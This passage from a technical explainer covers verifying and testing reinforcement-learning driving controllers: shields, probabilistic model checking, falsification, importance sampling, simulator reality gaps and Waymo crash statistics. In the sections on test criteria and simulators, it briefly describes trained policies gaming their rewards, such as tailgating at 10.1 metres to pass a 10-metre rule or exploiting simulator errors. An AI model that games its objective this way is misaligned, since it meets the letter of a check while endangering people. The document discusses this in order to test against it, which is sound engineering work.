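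The verifier ran for 1.9 hours and returned 11,059 regions of counterexamples. Simulating one drive from each region produced 8,713 crashes when the car ahead braked hard, all of which the 1,000 test drives had missed. This is the clearest evidence for proof over sampling, since the two methods gave opposite results for the same network. Computing time is a concern, though, because it grows exponentially with network size, and 32 units is tiny for a modern driving policy.

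### Calculating the probability of a violation

Proving that a car is safe in the worst case can require it to drive more cautiously than traffic allows. For example, a car that must be safe whatever a pedestrian does may never get through a junction. Probabilistic model checking uses probabilities instead of assuming the worst case. Like the model checking of reward functions, it explores every state of a model, but it calculates how likely a rule is to hold.

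An early driving example is Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*. Their car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, avoiding another car and a pedestrian. They divided positions into steps of 2 metres and vehicle speeds into steps of 2 m/s, and calculated for every state s and action a the highest achievable probability of finishing the turn without a collision:

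$$P(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} P(s',a')$$

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Repeating the calculation spreads the values backwards from the goal, where P is 1, and from collisions, where it is 0. During and after training, the policy could choose only actions with P above 0.9999. If no action met that threshold, it had to take the safest one.

The grid gave 204 states for the car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. Together they make about 23 million combinations, so Bouton and colleagues solved the problem for each road user separately and allowed only actions that were acceptable for both. The policy itself was a network with three layers of 32 units. They ran 10,000 simulations for each method:

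| Policy, with a car and a pedestrian | Collisions | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.96% | 22 |
| Random choice of acceptable actions | 0% | 87 |
| Reinforcement learning with acceptable actions | 0% | 28 |

The guarantee doesn't in general carry over to the trained policy, although Bouton and colleagues conclude that it does. P(s, a) applies to a car that takes one action and then drives as safely as possible, but the trained policy may take another risk at the next step. A policy with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision at each of 28 steps would collide in about 0.28% of drives, even though every action passed the test. The simulations suggest that the risk didn't accumulate this way, but 10,000 drives are too few to confirm a collision rate below one in 10,000.

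The number of states is still a serious obstacle. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), from a competition between verification tools, includes an automated vehicle with seven state variables. This example has no neural network, because the software constructs the controller itself. Even a coarse grid has 157,500 states. Building the model took about 5 hours, and finding a controller took about 25 more. The certified probability of reaching the target was zero because no grid cell lay entirely inside the target, so the result shows only that the grid was too coarse. Halving the width of every cell would multiply their number by 128, to about 20 million.

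Another obstacle is obtaining the probabilities. Two papers estimate them from data for cameras and object detectors, using ranges instead of single numbers. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) takes the ranges from confidence intervals. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) applies a similar idea to automatic emergency braking, with the YOLO11 object detector in the CARLA simulator.

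Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 5% to 10% of frames, and the car has three frames in which braking would still prevent a crash. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all three is at most 0.1³, or one in 1,000. But if glare caused the first miss, the glare will probably still be there in the next frame. With a 50% chance of another miss after each one, the chance of missing all three can be as high as 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 40. The model therefore has to include whatever makes misses persist, because widening the range of miss rates for a single frame doesn't capture how one miss affects the next.

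### What the proofs assume

Each proof applies to a model, and the models leave out different things:

| Proof | Other road users | Sensors | The car itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akinwande and colleagues | One car ahead, braking in a fixed way | Exact | Known equations, in steps of 0.1 seconds |
| Prebet and colleagues | One car in the same lane, with limits on speed, braking and acceleration | Exact | A minimum braking strength and a maximum reaction time |
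| Bouton and colleagues | Known probabilities of each movement | Exact, including the other car's intended route | Simple motion, braking at up to 4 m/s² |

The one-lane proof makes the weakest assumptions about how the other car drives, but it considers only one other car at a time. The fallback is to brake for a car ahead and to accelerate away from a car behind. A car with close traffic both ahead and behind can't do both. The proof also no longer applies if a vehicle cuts in from the next lane and leaves a gap below the minimum, which may happen.

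The monitor also relies on the measured gap. If the sensor's error is known to be at most 3 metres, engineers can allow for it by requiring a measured gap of 28 metres instead of 25 before the car may hold its speed. This margin doesn't help if the sensor misses a car completely, because there is no measured gap to correct.

Weaker braking on a wet road invalidates the numbers, as it does for the safe-distance formula. If braking drops from 5 to 4 m/s², the minimum gap rises from 15 to 25 metres, but a monitor still set for 5 m/s² would classify a 16-metre gap as safe.

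The software around the controller sometimes breaks the assumption. In the default set-up of the simulator that Prebet and colleagues used, the "brake" action lowers the car's target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up towards 15 m/s when it "brakes". A shield that forced this action in an emergency would increase the danger. The researchers found the mismatch by comparing the simulator with its written specification, and trained their networks to control acceleration directly instead.

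Designers also have to decide what a shield does when its surroundings don't behave as its model predicts. The original shield acts only when the predictions hold. In this simulator, that rule would have switched it off most of the time, so Prebet and colleagues relaxed the check. They also had to widen the shield's speed limits because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside them. A shield that keeps acting when the model's predictions fail may still prevent crashes, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

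### Whether a shield makes the reward irrelevant

If a shield blocks every action that could break a rule, the quality of the reward seems not to matter for safety. The best evidence is the random policy at the junction, which had learned nothing from any reward yet had no collisions in 10,000 drives. Bouton and colleagues argue that the reward then only has to encourage efficiency, which makes it easier to design. Without a shield, they had found the reward hard to design because a collision penalty of 5 left the car standing at its starting position.

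However, a shield enforces only the rules built into it. The one-lane monitor prevents collisions with the car ahead but does nothing about red lights or pedestrians, so if the reward omits them too, the car may still ignore them. The reward also determines how the car drives within the shield's limits. If it favours short gaps, the car will settle about 25 metres behind the car ahead at 20 m/s, a gap of 1.25 seconds instead of the two seconds that the Highway Code advises. That leaves no margin, so any error in the assumed braking or reaction time could cause a crash. A reward that kept the car at 40 metres would leave room for the same error.

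The shield may also repeat a mistake in the reward if both come from the same specification. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a highway shield that enforces a distance of 20 metres, with no tolerance for risk and no time limit. Computing it took between 0.1 and 50 seconds, depending on the number of lanes and whether the car could change speed. The car can travel at up to 29 m/s, and at that speed it covers 20 metres in 0.7 seconds. With the braking figures used above, it would need about 46 metres to hold its speed safely. The 20-metre rule may be adequate in a simulator where cars seldom brake hard. On a real motorway, the shield would let the car follow too closely, and a reward based on the same distance would not penalise it for doing so.

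A policy trained behind a shield can also come to depend on it. The car at the junction never received a collision penalty because it never collided, and Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that its value estimates are inaccurate for the states it avoided. If the shield fails or its model is wrong, the car may enter those states with a policy that has learned nothing useful about them. Frequent interventions can be a problem even when the shield works, because sudden braking is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous with a car close behind.

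Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Reinforcement Learning*, recommends putting the proved rule into the reward as well as the monitor, so that the policy learns to follow the rule and the monitor rarely has to act. He and Qian derived a reward from a verified model for this purpose. Engineers can check whether the policy has learned the rule by counting how often the monitor intervenes and by running the policy in simulation with the monitor switched off.

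Defenders of shields can reply that shields still have their main benefit, which is that they leave engineers with less to prove. With a shield, engineers no longer have to argue that a network with thousands of weights never picks a dangerous action. They have to show that the shield's rule is right, that its code is correct, and that the brakes, sensors and reaction time meet the stated limits. Engineers already know how to test brakes and measure delays. The reward audit can then concentrate on rules outside the shield and on how often the car drives close to its limits.

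This reply is convincing for following another car, where a few measurable quantities describe the worst case. It is much weaker for a pedestrian standing at the kerb. A shield that allowed for everything she might do would often keep the car from moving, and one that relied on probabilities would need a reliable model of how pedestrians behave. Researchers have also tested most shields for self-driving cars only in simulation, according to the review of earlier work in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025).

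## Testing the trained controller in simulation

Proofs cover every drive that a model allows, but the network Prebet and colleagues checked had only 32 units. Simulation tests can handle much larger networks because they measure only how the car drives.

Testers may want to find violations so that engineers can fix them, or to estimate how often violations happen. To find violations, they should concentrate on the most dangerous scenarios. If they want an estimate, they need to sample scenarios in the same proportions as in traffic, or correct for the difference.

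### Searching for violations

Falsification treats a test as a search problem. It has four steps:

1. Describe a scenario with a few adjustable numbers.
2. Choose values for them and run the simulation.
3. Compute the robustness of the rule for that drive.
4. Change the values in a direction that lowers the robustness, and repeat until it is negative or time runs out.

Suppose another vehicle cuts in ahead of the trained car, and the tester can vary the gap it leaves and how much slower it is travelling. The rule is the 10-metre gap. The trained car reacts after one second and then brakes at 3 m/s², although the tester doesn't know this. If the vehicle leaves g metres and is s m/s slower, the robustness is

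$$\rho = g - s - \frac{s^2}{6} - 10$$

A search might then go as follows:

| Run | Gap left | Speed difference | Robustness | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 3 m/s | +15.5 | Try a shorter gap |
| 2 | 25 m | 3 m/s | +10.5 | Try a slower vehicle |
| 3 | 25 m | 6 m/s | +3 | Try a longer gap |
| 4 | 28 m | 6 m/s | +6 | Return to run 3 and shorten the gap |
| 5 | 20 m | 6 m/s | −2 | Stop, because the car broke the rule |

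Real searches are harder because robustness can jump or level off as the scenario's numbers change. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) attributes this to the nested minimums and maximums in the formula and to the complexity of the simulator. Most tools therefore don't rely on slopes. Many use simulated annealing, which occasionally accepts a safer scenario to escape one where every small change makes the drive safer.

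The search can still miss violations that exist. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used rules chosen so that simulated annealing could break them in 55% to 90% of attempts. In the other 10% to 45%, the same search on the same system found no violation.

When a scenario has only a few adjustable numbers, testing random values may be enough. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. The car's centre always had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. Of 1,294 random tests, 2% broke this requirement. The unsafe cases followed no simple pattern, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have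 missed them.

### Learned adversaries

Another approach is to train a second policy to control the surrounding traffic and reward it for making the tested car break its rules. *Autonomous Vehicle Design Conformity Validation in Simulation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a tester to find where an adaptive cruise control system departs from its design requirements. Whoever designs the tester's reward must again choose whether to add several objectives together or keep them separate.

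In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the two options on Interfuser, a driving system that turns camera and lidar data into driving commands, in the CARLA simulator. The tester controlled two other vehicles, and at each of up to five steps it could make one of them keep its lane, move left, move right, speed up, slow down or brake hard. The five requirements covered distance, time to collision, finishing the route, smooth acceleration and keeping up with traffic. Wu and colleagues trained testers for all ten pairs of requirements on six roads, for 1,200 episodes each, and then ran 100 test episodes. In a pilot study, both kinds of tester clearly beat random search.

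The averages over all pairs and roads, scaled from 0 to 1, were close:

| Measure | Separate objectives | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that broke a given requirement | 0.595 | 0.561 |
| Severity of those violations | 0.543 | 0.586 |
| Episodes that broke both requirements | 0.323 | 0.272 |
| Severity of those violations | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| Collisions | 0.452 | 0.438 |

Keeping the objectives separate produced slightly more violations and more varied scenarios, while summing them produced violations that were slightly more severe. The difference in collisions was not statistically significant.

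The results varied widely between pairs of requirements, which the averages do not show. When the tester targeted traffic speed together with either route completion or smooth acceleration, the odds of a collision were 12 to 13 times as high with separate objectives. When it targeted time to collision and smooth acceleration, they were half as high with separate objectives. An engineer with the resources should therefore run both kinds of tester. On the road with oncoming traffic, neither tester caused a collision. The car may drive well there, or both testers may have failed to find its weakness.

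An adversary can also cause unavoidable crashes, from which testers learn nothing about the controller. To address this, Zeng and colleagues' scenario generator first plans an attack against a car that hasn't reacted. It then keeps the attack fixed and looks for a legitimate response by the car, which can use information about the attacker only once the attack has begun. Zeng and colleagues report that learned planners failed more often on these scenarios than on the original traffic scenes.

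### Random sampling and the rule of three

To estimate how often a car breaks a rule, the tester draws scenarios at random from a model of traffic and divides the number of violations by the number of runs. The relative error of this estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of violations, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 violations. If the car breaks the rule once in 10,000 runs, the tester needs about a million runs.

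Often there are no violations at all. If the true rate is p, the probability that N independent drives all pass is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If N independent scenarios produce no violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. With 3,000 scenarios, the bound is about 0.1%. A bound of one in a million needs about 3 million scenarios. At 30 seconds each, they would take one simulator almost three years, or 100 simulators about ten days. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

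By this rule, the 10,000 collision-free drives at Bouton and colleagues' junction put an upper bound of 0.03% on the collision rate, three times their target of one in 10,000. The 1,000 collision-free drives of Prebet and colleagues' second network put the bound at 0.3%, but a verifier then found thousands of starting points that led to a crash. The two results are consistent because the bound limits how often such starting points come up in the test traffic, while the verifier searches for them regardless of how often they come up.

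The calculation assumes that every scenario has the same chance of failure and that the results are independent. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates and changing environments can break these assumptions. Near-duplicate scenarios can also break them. If a tester makes 3,000 scenarios by slightly varying 300 recorded ones, and the variants of each scenario always give the same result, they count as only 300 scenarios and the bound is 1%. Retraining produces a new controller, so the count has to start again, preferably with new scenarios.

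### Importance sampling

Random sampling spends most of its time on uneventful drives. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the test and then corrects for this in the arithmetic. If a scenario x has probability p(x) in traffic and q(x) in the test, each violation counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x):

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{drive } i \text{ breaks the rule}]$$

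Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one drive out of 10,000, and the trained car breaks the gap rule in one in 20 of those drives and in no others. The true violation rate is then five in a million. The tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half of 2,000 simulated drives and sees 50 violations. Each violation has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/2,000, or five in a million. The relative error is about 14%. Random sampling at the true braking rate would need about 10 million drives for the same error.

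The correction works only if the test can produce every kind of violation. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states this condition formally, and *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) notes that the method can fail when the test scenarios cover the real ones poorly. Suppose the car also fails whenever a tyre lies in the road, which happens in one drive in 10,000, but the test includes a tyre in only one drive in a million. The tester will almost certainly see no tyre in 2,000 runs and will report a rate about 20 times too low. If a tyre appears, that one violation has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 5%.

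Recent work tries to make such estimates more trustworthy and apply them to real products. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bound holds, with a stated confidence, for a finite number of samples. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a commercial self-driving truck's software in a highway cut-in, adding noise to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Random sampling found no failures, but two learned sampling methods did. The paper then looks for patterns in the noise that caused the failures, which can point to the fault in the perception software.

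Scenarios from a falsifier don't have usable weights, because each run depends on the results of earlier ones and the tester cannot tell how likely the search was to pick a given scenario. In the cut-in example, finding a violation on the fifth run does not mean that the car fails in one cut-in out of five. The rule of three doesn't apply to a search that finds no violation either, because the search may get stuck and run almost the same test 3,000 times. The tester can still use a search to find where the car is weak, design a sampling distribution that covers those areas as well as the rest of traffic, and draw new scenarios from it.

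### When the test uses the same formula as the reward

A test that uses the formula behind the reward as its pass criterion cannot reveal errors in that formula. The formula is still an obvious choice, because it is the specification and the code already exists. Suppose a car trained on the 10-metre rule learns to follow at 10.1 metres on a motorway at 112 km/h. Every drive has a robustness of +0.1 and passes. Three million such drives would show with 95% confidence that the car breaks the formula less than once in a million drives, even though it was tailgating in all of them.

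Generating the test software automatically doesn't solve this. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta use software to build the monitor directly from the formal property under test, so the monitor reproduces any mistake in that property.

Testing against the original formula is still necessary because it shows whether training worked. To find errors in the formula, testers need at least one criterion from another source.

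**Separately written monitors.** A second engineer can write a monitor from the legal text without seeing the reward, preferably using different quantities. A monitor based on the two-second rule would immediately reject the car at 10.1 metres. This reduces the risk of a shared error but doesn't remove it, because both engineers can misread the same clause in the same way.

Wu and colleagues' results show how a second measure can reveal a fault in the first. They counted no violations of the time-to-collision requirement and suggested that Interfuser handles it strictly, but they also recorded collisions in tests that targeted this requirement. One likely explanation is that they averaged the lowest time to collision over the steps of an episode before comparing it with the one-second threshold. A car with 4 seconds to spare in four steps and none in the fifth averages 3.2 seconds, so it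 passes despite the crash. Averaging in the test repeats the average-gap mistake.

**Human review.** People can watch drives and judge them without a formula. Fremont and colleagues did this after repeating some of their tests with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. In the run where the car hit the dummy, their centres came within 2.06 metres of each other, a robustness of −0.44. In another run they came within 1.58 metres, a robustness of −0.92, but did not collide. The formula gave the collision the better score because it ignores the car's shape. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, while the side is only 0.95 metres from it. Reviewers can't watch three million drives, so they should concentrate on those that only just passed, plus a random sample of the rest.

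**Injury-risk measures** use data from real crashes to estimate how badly a collision would hurt someone, based on the impact speed and who was hit. They don't depend on how traffic rules are worded, and they can distinguish between controllers with the same number of violations. For example, a car that hits something at 40 km/h has 64 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 5 km/h. But these measures only cover collisions, so they would miss the tailgating car until the car ahead braked hard.

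Engineers can leave some rules out of the reward and use them only in tests. Good candidates are rules that a good driver would satisfy anyway, such as rarely needing to brake hard. A car that keeps a safe gap to the car ahead only by constantly braking hard would fail this rule. Withholding a red-light rule would be less informative, because a car trained without one will probably run red lights. Once engineers adjust the reward in response to a test result, the withheld rule has influenced training and they need a new one.

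### Scenario coverage

Coverage is the share of a list of situations that the tests have included. Testing each situation once gives full coverage but doesn't show how common each situation is. The lists can be very long. Wu and colleagues' tester chose among 12 actions at each of five steps, which gives 248,832 possible sequences for each road, so 100 test episodes could include at most 0.04% of them. In practice, testers group similar situations and try to cover each group.

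Goyal and colleagues use a model checker to create the scenarios. They list combinations of movements by the surrounding vehicles, such as one car changing into the lane ahead and then another doing the same. For each combination, they try to prove with the model checker that it can't happen in a simplified model of the highway. If it can, software turns the model checker's counterexample into a CARLA test by filling in details, such as an exact time between 16:00 and 22:00 for "dusk".

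The simulated traffic doesn't always do what the test intended, so the monitor checks two things:

| | The car satisfied the property | The car broke the property |
|---|---|---|
| The intended situation occurred | A relevant pass | A relevant failure |
| The intended situation did not occur | A pass in some other situation | A failure in some other situation |

Only the first row should count towards coverage. Without this check, a tester could report 1,000 passed cut-in tests even if the other vehicle had stayed in its own lane in half of them.

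Full coverage of a list also doesn't show how the car handles situations missing from it. A list of highway manoeuvres contains no pedestrians, and a car can pass one version of a cut-in and fail another with a slightly shorter gap. Testers can reduce the second problem by running a falsification search within each group.

### Whether simulator results hold for real vehicles

A simulator can hide failures that occur in reality or show failures that don't. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, they reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, only 61 of which measured it in more than one way, for example by comparing both the sensor data and the car's behaviour. Some recent simulators create camera images with diffusion models or by reconstructing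 recorded scenes, but more realistic images don't prove that a test would have the same result on the road.

The most direct check is to run the same scenarios in both. Fremont and colleagues took seven of their simulated cases to a test track in California, of which their simulator contained a detailed copy. A real car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, completed 23 runs with the pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform:

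| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 5 | 0 |

Simulation was therefore a good way to choose track tests, which matters because eight people needed a full day for about 25 runs. It predicted individual drives much less accurately. In the one unexpected failure, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Even with the measured timings fed back into the simulator, the simulated and real paths differed so much that the researchers ruled out deriving guarantees about the real car from simulation alone. The samples were also small, so with five unsafe runs out of eight, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths.

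Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for the cause of such differences with a small model car on indoor tracks. They compared ordinary simulation and real driving with two mixtures. In the first, the real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the software added virtual objects to real sensor data. One controller steered from camera images with a neural network, and the other used lidar and conventional planning. On an easy layout nobody saw a failure in any setting. The harder tests gave these failure counts:

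| Controller and test | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles near a turn | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, obstacles near a turn | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Ordinary simulation was wrong in three of the four tests. It indicated a problem that didn't exist in the first and missed real problems in the next two. These errors came mainly from sensing. When the researchers gave the lidar controller the true positions of the obstacles, it had no failures in reality or in simulation. The simulated car also moved inaccurately, with a turning radius 45% too small on left turns, but the results were still wrong when the researchers used the real car with simulated sensors.

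The lidar controller shows why running more simulations can't make up for an inaccurate simulator. If it never fails in simulation, three million runs would bound its simulated failure rate at one in a million, yet the real car fails half the time. This evidence is limited, because driving a model car indoors is very different from driving on a motorway and each result comes from at most eight runs.

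Engineers can miss flaws in a controller trained by reinforcement learning if they test it in the simulator it trained in. The policy may have learned to exploit an error in that simulator, such as brakes that are too strong, and the test would contain the same error. A second simulator with different physics and sensor models can expose this, as long as it doesn't have the same error.

Checking a simulated failure against recorded data is cheaper than testing it on a track. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that takes a scenario in which the car failed in simulation and finds matching scenes in a set of labelled real recordings. Engineers can then run the perception software on the real sensor data and see whether it makes the same mistake. This works well for errors such as a missed pedestrian,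 but it can't fully test a late braking decision, because the traffic in a recording doesn't react to what the car does.

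## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

Driving on real roads avoids the errors of a simulator, but public road data consist mostly of crash counts for whole vehicles. A reward shapes only part of a vehicle's software, so an outsider couldn't learn anything about the reward from those counts without knowing how the developer trained the car.

### What developers disclose about their rewards

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, uses reinforcement learning in training. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that turns sensor data into objects and other structured information. According to Waymo, this structure provides "verifiable feedback signals" for reinforcement learning and for its Critic, which evaluates the driving. Waymo (2026) adds that reinforcement learning needs simulated traffic that reacts to the car, rather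 than traffic replayed from a recording.

A verifiable signal could be a check against a traffic rule or just a check for collisions. Waymo's account of these signals does not include any rules, weights or penalties, so nobody outside the company can use it to run the crash-or-park check or trace the reward to a traffic code. If the Critic uses the same signals as the reward, it will also miss any error in them.

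Researchers disclose much more. For example, *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* publishes a reward that scores a broken rule −1 and a satisfied one +1. But a system trained with a published reward has not necessarily driven a car in traffic. *DriveDPO* (2025) cites an early system that learned lane following on a real vehicle, using one camera and a reward based on distance. That system is evidence that reinforcement learning can work on a real car, but not that a reward built from traffic rules can.

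*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) addresses the step in between, adapting released driving models to real vehicles. A reward that scored only the car's planned path produced the best scores when nothing responded to the plan, but the lowest success rate when the car had to drive the path and deal with the results. A training method that also tracked the car's own motion raised the success rate from 82.2% for the released model to 95.2%. These are benchmark results, so they don't establish how either version drives in traffic.

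### Crash rates for a driverless fleet

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The paper is a preprint submitted to a journal.

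The researchers' main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Companies had to report almost any contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, but human drivers report only about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read the reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of 736 crashes on public roads across all companies. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

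| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Someone injured, nobody killed | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side impact or angled | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

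Nobody died in the 64 crashes, but this is weak evidence about the rate of fatal crashes. Human drivers average about 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles, so they would have about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
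|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exact. Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

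### Objections to the human benchmark

Average human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects in its headline that human driving is too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues accept that a fleet isn't necessarily safe just because it crashes less than people do. They compared the fleet with how people actually drive, not with how well people could drive. In some of its other research, Waymo uses a stricter standard, a driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard, but the crash rate of such drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they cover.

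Even average crash rates are hard to measure. For human drivers in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS give a rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo gives 6.71. Waymo raises the human figure by nearly half to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The two comparisons also cover different years and draw the city's boundaries differently. Their estimates of how much lower Waymo's injury crash rate is differ less, at 76% (IIHS) and 90% (Waymo) in San Francisco, and 81% and 71% in Phoenix. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but much less safe to quote an exact percentage.

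Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined driverless crashes from all companies that report to the regulator. Among the more serious crashes, 14% of those with an empty car injured someone, compared with 44% of those with people on board and 66% of comparable human crashes. Leaving out the empty cars narrows the gap between driverless and human crashes by about 42%. Waymo replies that airbag deployments have fallen about as much as injuries, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

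The most serious limitation may be that these rates describe only the company that chose to publish its mileage. The IIHS data include 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, but the researchers couldn't calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage.

### Why a low crash rate doesn't show compliance

Crash data provide some evidence about particular rules. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind only twice in 50 million miles, which suggests that they keep a reasonable gap or brake promptly. But the count doesn't show which, because a car that tailgates and brakes very quickly could have the same record as one that stays two seconds behind.

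Most violations don't cause a crash. Suppose a fleet illegally passes stopped school buses 100 times a year, and one pass in 10,000 hits a child. The fleet would have one such collision per century on average, so crash data would rarely reveal the violations.

A total can also hide a poor record on one rule, just as a weighted sum of rewards can. In the IIHS data, the overall crash rate was 68% below the human rate, but the rate for crashes involving cyclists was 19% above it. That category contained only three crashes, and Waymo's larger dataset has 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists than its benchmark. Still, if there had been a problem with cyclists, the overall rate would not have revealed it.

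A crash also does not imply that the car broke a rule. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to only 10 of the 64 crashes.

### How many miles are enough, and for which software

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety on the road. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths can claim with 95% confidence to be below that rate after

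$$N = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but the company still considers its mileage too small to test for a difference in fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo's total combines many software releases. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group, and that researchers commonly combine versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking.

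This is reasonable for measuring what the service has done so far, but it is weaker evidence about the software in the cars today. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives a new release every six weeks. Each release then drives 24 million miles, less than a tenth of what the calculation requires. The earlier miles are still some evidence about the new release if most of the software is the same, but someone has to argue that the change couldn't have made the driving worse. Waymo therefore doesn't rely on past mileage alone, and according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025), it assesses readiness against twelve acceptance criteria, including before it deploys safety-relevant software updates.

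### The car that pulled over after hitting a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car couldn't stop in time and hit the pedestrian too, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. It then tried to pull over out of traffic, dragged the pedestrian forward and stopped on top of them.

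After a minor collision, a car should usually pull over, because a car stopped in the road can cause another crash, but it must stay still if a person is underneath. In its recall filing, which NHTSA quotes, Cruise said that its collision detection subsystem could make the car pull over when that was "not the desired post-collision response", for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise had already paused its driverless fleet on 26 October. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and Krisher (2023) reported that the updated software would keep them stationary in similar cases.

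Cruise attributed the defect to a subsystem, not to a reward function. The case also raises a question about the specification, because an engineer could write the exception in two ways:

- After a collision, pull over unless the car detects that someone may be underneath.
- After a collision, stay still unless the car has confirmed that nobody is underneath.
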